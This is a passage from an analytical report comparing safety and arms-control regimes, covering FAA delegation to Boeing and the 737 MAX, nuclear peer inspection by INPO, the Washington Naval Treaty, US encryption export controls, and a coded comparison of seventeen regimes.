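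Regional differences suggest that oversight matters. According to Connecting Travel, Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.32 worldwide. African airlines buy aircraft from the same manufacturers as airlines elsewhere, though older aircraft and poorer airports probably explain part of the gap. Regulation has very likely saved many lives, but the evidence is not good enough to put a percentage on its contribution.

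### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. It has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing, so the agency could not repeat all of Boeing's analysis. Boeing pays the employees who do this work, but they legally represent the FAA. In January 2011 the oil spill commission praised the arrangement as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

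Boeing launched the 737 MAX later that year. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of the 737, with an amended type certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed.

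Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about that change. The FAA also delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

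In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond to a false activation. That December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

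The House committee's final report blamed factors including production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and the conflicting loyalties of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). AirInsight (2020) adds that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed internal concerns about MCAS. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the undisclosed simulator result supports its main criticism. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger if Boeing had withheld the same data from them, but they would have had less reason to accept Boeing's assumptions because they did not work for the company.

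### Reforms and the return of delegation

In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring fuller safety assessments and more attention to how pilots actually behave. The MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, is the first airliner to go through all the law's requirements, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Boeing also plans to install throughout the MAX family the MAX 10's improved system for measuring the angle of the airflow. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole fleet.

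The FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return this work to Boeing in 2023. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria for the attempt, and that the 787 decision rested on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month. *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* reports that the agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in March 2026.

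From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found that their results were comparable over eight months and returned the task to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. This was a much better test than the one in 2023, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The test covered only whether finished aircraft matched the approved design. The two MAX crashes happened because the approved design was dangerous, so the results are little evidence of whether Boeing can safely approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

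### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told power companies to set and police their own standards on top of those set by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors check whether a plant is well run, while international safeguards inspectors look for missing nuclear material.

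The oil spill commission's report describes INPO's methods as of 2010. About twenty people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data and two weeks on site. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the managers they were judging.

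Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear operators and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged plants with better grades less. A company that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance unless it showed that its oversight was equally strong, and none had left.

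Peer pressure sometimes worked only with the NRC's backing. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. The company did not fix the problems, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's book and the main study of INPO, calls this system communitarian regulation. The companies had largely ignored each other before 1979, but Three Mile Island showed them that one badly run plant could threaten them all. Rees notes that they also wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

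American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. But plants earn more when they run more, so their owners had reason to improve them anyway, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979.

American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melting. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the probability of this record would be below 2%. The annual risk was therefore probably lower than 1 in 1,000, but the calculation does not show how much INPO, the NRC or better equipment each contributed.

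### When established firms want regulation

An example shows why firms may support a safety rule that they would not follow alone. Suppose each of 26 companies can spend $20 million a year to cut its own chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost its owner $1 billion, the expected saving is only $10 million, so no company spends the money. Now suppose an accident at one company also costs each of the others $100 million, because the public turns against the whole industry. A rule that makes every company spend the money saves each one an expected $10 million on its own accidents and $25 million (25 × $1 million) on the others', for a total of $35 million, which is more than the $20 million it spends.

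Liability can also give a plant's owner a financial reason to take precautions. If the owner had to pay $2.5 billion for an accident, the precautions would save it $25 million a year and be worth buying even without a rule. American law makes every reactor operator contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant owner's insurance, which gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants.

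Customers add pressure if they can go elsewhere. Passengers can refuse to fly, but motorists cannot tell which company's well produced their petrol. Rules can also hurt rivals more than established firms, as DuPont expected when it backed limits on CFCs. A company that already sells thousands of airliners can more easily afford aircraft certification. Firms may also prefer one national rule to many local ones. American aviation companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s, and federal law stops states from setting their own radiation-safety rules for reactors.

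Offshore oil companies shared a reputation too, but they resisted stronger rules before the 2010 spill. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Federal law generally capped a company's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs. The industry also included many small operators with little to spend on safety. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fall in airline accidents that regulation matters, though working practices also differed.

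### Telling support from capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Firms can therefore support a regulator because it makes the industry safer, or because they have come to steer it for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. The regulator's decisions in cases where a firm's interests conflict with public safety are better evidence of whether it has been captured than the firm's praise.

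Some of these decisions are evidence against regulatory capture. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom, and the FAA limited Boeing's production for almost two years. The FAA also did not certify the MAX 7 until August 2026, although Boeing had once expected approval before the end of 2022.

Other cases suggest regulatory capture. The House investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the plant delay the shutdown during which they found the damage, and its inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner was a major reason for that decision.

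Slow enforcement is weaker evidence of industry influence, because an agency can also be slow when it lacks staff. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 nuclear plants had not made, but the count alone does not show that the industry caused the delay.

Regulators need stronger powers to obtain information when the problem is concealment, such as a company hiding a dangerous test result, and more independence when the problem is capture, such as an agency overruling its own specialists to please a company. The MAX case involved both problems. Firms can also bypass the regulator by appealing to legislators, as when Congress waived a new standard for cockpit alerts that would have applied to the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

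INPO is hard to judge because its grades are secret. An industry-sponsored review in the 1980s recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the companies refused. Secrecy encourages managers to speak openly, but it keeps outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient with its paying members.

### The eight conditions in 1944 and 1979

| Condition | Chicago Convention, 1944 | INPO and the NRC, 1979 |
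|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Partly met |
| Verifiability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Available substitutes | Met | Met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Low military value | Met | Met |
| Industry support | Met | Met |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | Met |
| Expert agreement | Met | Partly met |

Approved aircraft and well-run plants count as substitutes for unsafe ones. Separability is only partly met because an operator can quickly go from safe to unsafe by skipping maintenance. Dozens of American power companies were key actors in 1979, since one bad accident at any of them could have defeated the purpose of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Soviet Union did not join the Chicago Convention on civil aviation until 1970. The American nuclear regime needed the backing of only one great power, the United States.

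Civil aviation gets a high grade as of late 2026. For decades, regulators' orders have changed how companies build, repair and fly aircraft, and fatal accidents are now very rare. Delegated design approval alone would get a low grade for the 2010s, because the Boeing 737 MAX deaths were avoidable. American nuclear supervision also gets a high grade, but with less confidence, because serious accidents are too rare to test it well and the Davis-Besse plant came close to one.

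## Warship limits, encryption controls and what failures share

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had only five parties, their governments strongly supported it, and the battleships it limited were too big to hide, yet it ended after less than fifteen years. American export controls on strong encryption (codes that outsiders cannot realistically break) had none of these advantages. They covered a product anyone could copy and many foreign firms also supplied, and most of the American computer industry wanted the controls gone. The US government largely gave them up in 2000.

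### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships each navy should scrap. The treaty that followed in February capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. These are the limits in the treaty text, as published in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

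| Party | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to start building any for ten years. They had six months to make their surplus ships useless for war and another year to finish scrapping them.

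Japan wanted 70% of American naval strength, which its planners thought they needed to win a war in the western Pacific. American code-breakers confirmed from intercepted Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would settle for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the region. *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (Hone, 1979) describes the aim as leaving each navy able to defend itself while making an offensive war too risky.

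The ratio favored Japan in one respect, because Japan would have fallen much further behind in an unlimited race. Its economy was only 18% the size of America's, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on Naval Gazing, a hobby historian's blog.

For five years the treaty seemed to work very well. Navies scrapped ships exactly as it directed and governments cut their naval budgets, according to a 2010 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's history magazine. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the treaty only formalized decisions that governments had already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan on the assumption of no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister admitted that Japan could not build its planned fleet, and said he wanted to drop the plan when he got the chance. This suggests that the treaty changed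 governments' plans less than the list of scrapped ships implies. But the minister still needed that chance, which came when the United States offered to make matching cuts.

### Cruisers, false weights and Japan's exit

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. Britain refused because it wanted 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, so the treaty let each navy build any number of ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Navies soon built cruisers up to those limits. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

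A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited them for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy stayed out of that part. Extending the limits to cruisers had taken eight years, and the treaties lost much of their support in Japan as a result. Japanese admirals had again demanded 70% of American strength. They got 69.75% across the smaller ships but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, which they cared about most. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overrule them. Later that year a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy's senior posts.

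Japan also cheated on the size of its ships. The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments could count a navy's ships but had no way to weigh them. Each government reported its own ships' "standard displacement", their weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide about 30% excess weight, enough to turn a 10,000-ton cruiser into a 13,000-ton one, and names Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst case. The United States stretched the rules more openly. It listed two 36,000-ton carriers at 33,000 tons, claiming an allowance for extra protection against air and submarine attack. None of this caused the treaty to collapse, because no navy could hide an extra battleship.

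The treaty ended lawfully. It was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless one of the five parties gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan asked the other parties to give notice jointly, and they refused. It then gave notice alone in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan demanded an end to the ratio system. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that nations with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments.

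The United States and Britain did not try very hard to save the treaty. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, both expected to win a new arms race, and by then politicians saw shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression instead of a waste of money.

Costlow adds that hopes for further limits slowed American and British rearmament, which gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before its advantage disappeared. This fits badly with his claim that the treaty only ratified earlier decisions, because if governments would have built few ships anyway, the treaty did not cause their weakness. Congress also authorised more than a hundred new ships in 1934, while the treaty was still in force.

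### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles their number. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, the length the US government's civilian standard had used since 1977.

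Armed forces and governments were almost the only users of strong encryption until the 1970s, when academics began to publish new methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to control their research and failed. It had more success with exports. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so every sale abroad needed a licence that named the product and the final customer. Approval could take months, and firms that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was. The law applied even when the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

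The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted its use there. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they often sold the weaker one to everyone. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quickly approve certain products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

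In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted messages with 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, which officials could combine to decrypt a suspect's messages. Hardly anyone adopted the chip. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze discovered how to use its encryption while blocking the government's access. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* calls his discovery the chip's "final death blow".

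The government kept pursuing the idea of holding keys, called key escrow, after the chip failed. In 1996 it offered easier exports to firms that promised to build in a way to recover keys. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the end of the policy to the industry's warning that the policy would limit American firms' growth abroad. That explanation fits the timing better than Blaze's discovery does.

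### Why the controls failed

Export controls are harder to enforce on software than on machines because customs officers have little hope of stopping a file at the border. Philip Zimmermann's free email program, Pretty Good Privacy, used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code online without a licence. Two federal courts ruled for him, but the appeals court withdrew its decision for a rehearing that never took place.

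Public tests also showed that the permitted keys were weak. In January 1997 another Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, linked about 250 computers and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government relaxed the rules for 56-bit exports two months later, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

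Foreign companies were willing to supply them. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinate their export controls, to keep some limits on longer keys, though each member still decided how to apply them. News of Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, then convinced many European governments that they needed strong encryption themselves.

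Congress was also moving to loosen the controls. Five House committees approved a bill to do so in 1999, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that the committees' versions contradicted each other in places. That September, the administration announced that it would relax the controls. Since January 2000, American firms have been able to export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single government review.

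### Did the controls buy time?

Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. They opposed the controls and were employed by a computer company, which makes their conclusion more credible. But for most of those forty years few civilians wanted encryption, so it would probably have spread slowly even without the controls.

The controls mattered more in the 1990s. Vermeer judges that they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. Those users included spies and criminals, but the NSA also benefited when ordinary people sent their messages unprotected. Its equipment had to select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and widespread encryption, even if weak, would have made that much harder. The controls therefore probably gave the agency several years of easier mass interception. It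 is unclear how many, because encryption was also hard to build into products and few customers demanded it.

The delay harmed others. American firms lost some sales to foreign rivals, and the weak "export-grade" option remained in technical standards long after the controls ended. Vermeer notes that it was still causing security flaws in 2015, and that researchers linked it to flaws in emergency-service radios as late as 2023.

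### The eight conditions in 1922 and 1992

| Condition | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Encryption export controls, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Not met |
| Verifiability | Partly met | Not met |
| Available substitutes | Partly met | Not met |
| Separability | Met | Not met |
| Low military value | Not met | Not met |
| Industry support | No code | Not met |
| Great-power backing | Met | Partly met |
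| Expert agreement | Partly met | Not met |

Foreign encryption products don't count as substitutes, because they supplied what the controls restricted. Encryption doesn't meet the separability condition, because a system secure enough for a large bank transfer is also secure enough for a military secret. For the naval treaty, expert agreement is only "partly met" because most admirals thought the treaty endangered their country. Great-power backing drops to "partly met" in 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

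The Washington Naval Treaty gets a moderate grade for 1922 to 1936 and none afterwards. The encryption controls get a low grade for the 1990s, because they changed what American firms sold but could not stop foreign firms or free software.

### Six ways to fail

The failures so far fall into six classes. Refusal here includes open disregard of a rule as well as never accepting it.

| Class | Cases |
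|---|---|
| Lawful exit | Japan from the naval treaty; the United States from the ABM and INF treaties; North Korea from the NPT; five states from the Mine Ban Treaty |
| Secret cheating | Oil discharges before 1978; CFC-11; Iraq's nuclear programme; the Soviet biological programme; Syria's undeclared chemical weapons; the Novichok poisonings; He Jiankui's embryo editing; Japan's overweight cruisers |
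| Movement to an uncovered activity or country | Gas from cylinders in 1915; ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials; three-person IVF abroad; heavy cruisers; foreign encryption products |
| Technical change that empties the rule | Encryption software that anyone could copy |
| Refusal by key actors | The Baruch Plan; the 1907 balloon declaration; the biological verification protocol; the rules on bombing and submarines in wartime; Iraq's use of gas against Iran |
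| Decay of enforcement | New START after inspections stopped in 2020; the FAA's delegation to Boeing; the delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse |

Secret cheating is the most common problem, but it seldom ends a regime by itself. Illegal CFC-11 production fell after scientists exposed it, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions remain in force despite cheating. Cheating does more damage when it gives another party a reason to leave, as Russia's banned missile gave the United States in the case of the INF Treaty. Exit and refusal to join are usually worse because they can deprive the regime of an essential participant.

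Most of the lawful exits followed a change in the balance of power or in how threatened a state felt. The United States cited new missile threats, and the states leaving the Mine Ban Treaty cited Russia. Japan's reason, its lower rank under the naval treaty, was more unusual. The NPT also gives its parties unequal rights, yet it has lasted far longer.

The easiest failure to foresee is a shift to something the rule does not cover, because it usually follows from the rule's wording, as it did with the gas cylinders of 1915 and the heavy cruisers. The Montreal Protocol has handled this problem better than most regimes because its parties can keep adding chemicals to the controlled list. Only the encryption controls failed mainly because technical change made them unenforceable.

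### Research on treaty exit

Leaving a treaty is usually legal. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) notes that most international agreements set out how parties can end the relationship. Bang-Jensen distinguishes two patterns of withdrawal in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, and links a state's readiness to follow either one to factors such as political trust and the treaty's legal formality.

When a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members cooperate with it measurably less. *Damaged Relations* (2023) uses the United Nations' records of multilateral treaties to compare how often members and non-members of a treaty ratified other agreements with a state before and after it left. Members ratified 7 to 8% fewer agreements with that state afterwards. The comparison with non-members helps rule out that the state had become less cooperative with everyone. But the figure is an average over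 treaties of every kind, and a loss of this size would hardly deter a government that fears invasion.

Slowing withdrawal may not prevent it either. Many investment treaties contain a sunset clause that protects existing investments for years after a party withdraws. Wu (2024) studied 473 such treaties and found that states were more likely to withdraw unilaterally when the clause posed a longer-lasting threat to investment relations. This is a correlation in one field, and governments may have written long clauses into the treaties they trusted least. Studies of exit also miss most of the failures in the table, because those states either cheated without withdrawing or never joined.

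### Collapse or a finished job

A regime can end without failing if the danger has passed or another rule has replaced it. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research ended this way when containment rules took its place. Neither condition was met when the Washington Naval Treaty collapsed, and in 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old size limit. The treaty had still succeeded in restraining battleship construction for about fourteen years.

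The encryption controls are closer to plain failure. They gave American intelligence agencies some extra time, but the government never meant them to be temporary. It spent much of the 1990s trying to secure permanent access through key escrow, and abandoned the controls when it could no longer defend them.

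## Comparing the cases, condition by condition

The table below compares seventeen regimes to see whether the failures started from worse conditions than the successes. The codes describe conditions when the key actors decided whether to accept each regime. The table omits the 2001 biological verification protocol, which never took effect and has no grade. A dash means the regime had no industry to bind. A question mark means the evidence would also support a different code.

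| Regime | Grade | Few key actors | Verifiability | Available substitutes | Separability | Low military value | Industry support | Great-power backing | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | High | Met | Partly | Partly? | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly? |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | High | Not? | Partly | Not | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
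| Chicago Convention, 1944 | High | Met | Partly | Met? | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Met |
| US nuclear supervision, 1979 | High | Partly | Partly | Met? | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Partly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Moderate | Partly | Not | Partly? | Partly | Not | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| US-Soviet missile limits, 1972 | Moderate, 1987–2023 | Met | Met | Partly? | Met | Not | – | Met | Partly |
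| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Moderate | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Met |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Moderate | Not | Partly | Partly | Met | Not? | Partly | Not | Partly |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Moderate, 1922–1936 | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Not | – | Met | Partly |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Low | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly? | – | Partly | Not |
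| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low | Partly | Not | Met | Not | Partly? | – | Partly | Partly |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Low | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Met | – | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals on embryo editing, 2015 | Low | Not | Not | Partly | Partly | Met | – | Partly | Partly |
| Encryption export controls, 1992 | Low | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not | Partly | Not |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | Met | Not | Not | Partly | Not | – | Partly | Partly |
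| Balloon declaration, 1907 | None | Met | Met | Not | Not | Partly | – | Not | Partly |
| Submarine protocol, 1936 | None | Met | Met | Partly | Not | Not | – | Partly | Partly |

Some of the disputed codes, including those for aviation, nuclear power and nuclear weapons, depend on what counts as a substitute. Others depend on facts, such as how much armed forces valued germ weapons, gas and landmines.

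If high and moderate grades count as successes and the rest as failures, there are nine successes and eight failures.

| Condition | Successes: met / partly / not | Failures: met / partly / not |
|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | 4 / 3 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 2 |
| Verifiability | 1 / 7 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 4 |
| Available substitutes | 3 / 5 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| Separability | 3 / 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| Low military value | 3 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
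| Industry support | 3 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Great-power backing | 4 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 1 |
| Expert agreement | 2 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 2 |

### Actors, verification, substitutes and separability

Having few key actors was no more common among the successes than among the failures. The Baruch Plan failed with few key actors, and the Mine Ban Treaty partly succeeded with many. The best comparison is between the Washington Naval Treaty and the US-Soviet missile limits, which are coded the same on every condition except verifiability. The naval treaty had to rank five navies, and Japan, which resented its rank, eventually ended the treaty for everyone. The two superpowers could settle for rough equality, and one agreement or another limited their missiles for about fifty years. Better verification probably explains little of this difference, because Japan's overweight cruisers did not cause the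 naval treaty's collapse. Fear of nuclear war, which none of the eight conditions measures, may explain more.

Verifiability did not prevent failure either. States carried out gas attacks, air raids and sinkings even though these were all hard to hide. But half of the failures were unverifiable, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the only unverifiable success. The usual test of this condition is to compare the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The chemical convention, which has inspectors, did better than the biological one, which has none. But inspections may not explain the difference, because the conventions also differ on separability, great-power backing and expert agreement, and the Cold War ended between their signings.

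Oil tankers offer a cleaner comparison because the cases come from the same industry. Tanker owners ignored the discharge limit but fitted ballast tanks, partly because inspectors could see the tanks and partly because of the threat of detention in port.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements that verification is essential. They say the right to demand challenge inspections played a crucial role in making the Chemical Weapons Convention effective. But no state had used that right by 2025, so the convention's routine inspections are better evidence for their conclusion.

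Substitutes were in use in three successes and three failures. The Montreal Protocol is the best comparison, because methyl bromide had worse substitutes than CFCs and took longer to phase out under the same institutions. The only success without any substitute was the recombinant DNA pause, in which scientists were asked to wait a few months.

The successes and failures differ most clearly in separability. Every success had at least a partial line between harmful and useful activities, while four of the eight failures had none. The Mine Ban Treaty and the submarine protocol both covered weapons that armed forces valued. The mine treaty had more key actors, weaker verification and less great-power backing, yet it did better. An army can obey it by getting rid of its mines, while a submarine crew kept the same boat and torpedoes whether it obeyed or not. However, the submarine protocol applied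 during a world war, while most members of the mine treaty have been at peace.

### Military value, industry, great powers and experts

Low military value seems to make no difference by count, since four regimes succeeded and three failed without it. But the four successes required less of the states that valued the weapons most, either letting them keep some or leaving them outside the treaty. Among the failures, the Baruch Plan and the submarine protocol did neither.

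Members of the Mine Ban Treaty can also be compared with one another, because the five that left had the same rules as those that stayed but faced a greater threat.

In all six successes that bound an industry, the firms at least partly supported the regime. Only one of the eight failures is coded for industry support, so the table cannot show whether opposition usually causes failure. A better comparison is between American nuclear operators, who created their own inspectorate, and offshore oil companies, which resisted stronger rules, although the two industries also differed in liability and firm size.

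Some successes fully met the condition of great-power backing, and every failure at least partly lacked it. The only other conditions that fit this pattern are expert agreement and industry support, for which the evidence is thinner. The coding of great-power backing may contain some hindsight, because it depends on whether a great power pays for or enforces the rules, which often becomes clear only later. Landmines are a counterexample, since the ban that the United States, Russia and China rejected changed its members' behaviour more than the rules on use that all three accepted.

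A great power can also withdraw its support after a regime has begun. Wasil and colleagues cite the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as an example of how much a regime depends on key states keeping their commitments.

Thirteen of the seventeen regimes partly met the condition of expert agreement, so the table reveals little about its effect. The best comparison is the ozone regime before and after the science became firm in March 1988. Substitutes were improving at the same time, however, so the tighter rules that followed can't be attributed to the science alone.

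### What two databases of environmental regimes add

The Oslo-Seattle Project studied 14 regimes, 12 of them environmental. It treated different parts or periods of a regime as separate cases, which gave it 44, of which 37 were usable. Researchers wrote case studies and then scored them.

The project explains success by the type of problem and the capacity to solve it. A problem is malign when the parties' interests clash and benign when those interests mostly align. Coders rated each problem from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), based on how the parties saw it. Problems also differ in uncertainty, meaning how poorly people understand them. Problem-solving capacity combines the institutions, the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the people leading the effort.

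Breitmeier and colleagues report that the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (a 95% chance) when a high-capacity system dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign. The odds were 1 to 8 (about 11%) when a low-capacity system dealt with a malign and poorly understood problem. There were so few cases that coding a handful of them differently could change these figures considerably.

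The odds also refer to changing behaviour, which is easier than solving the underlying problem. According to Young, half of the Oslo-Seattle cases changed behaviour, but only 35% played a significant role in solving the problem.

Malignancy alone mattered less than the project's researchers had expected. Breitmeier and colleagues measured how strongly each factor was associated with changed behaviour while holding one other factor constant, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.36 for uncertainty but only −0.11 for malignancy. The two together were much more damaging than either alone.

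The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 elements. Two experts independently coded each of 80 elements, and one expert coded each of the other 12, giving 172 sets of codes. Some studies count each set as a separate case, which overstates the sample size because most elements were coded twice.

Knowledge has the most consistent support of the factors in the two databases. Breitmeier and colleagues looked for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that went with good or bad results. A solid understanding of the problem appeared in every combination linked to success in the International Regimes Database, and in all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data. It was not enough on its own, since many combinations linked to failure also included it.

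Powerful supporters seem to help a regime most when others need persuading, though this finding is fragile. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes did better when "pushers", the actors pressing for stronger action, were more powerful than those resisting it. The International Regimes Database showed a weak link in the opposite direction. Separating the cases by conflict of interest mostly resolved this discrepancy. The correlation between pushers' power and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely agreed. However, the pattern reverses if researchers measure conflict of interest by the incentive to break the rules.

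Majority voting was associated with slightly better results than consensus in most tests, though the difference was rarely statistically significant. It seems to help mainly when the members pushing for stronger rules have enough support to win the vote. That fits the ozone regime, whose members can tighten limits by a two-thirds majority.

The databases also show higher compliance in regimes with deep and dense rules, whereas Downs and colleagues expected states to comply mostly with shallow agreements. But legally binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to solving problems. Breitmeier and colleagues, citing Downs and colleagues, suggest that states may commit to less when the commitment is binding.

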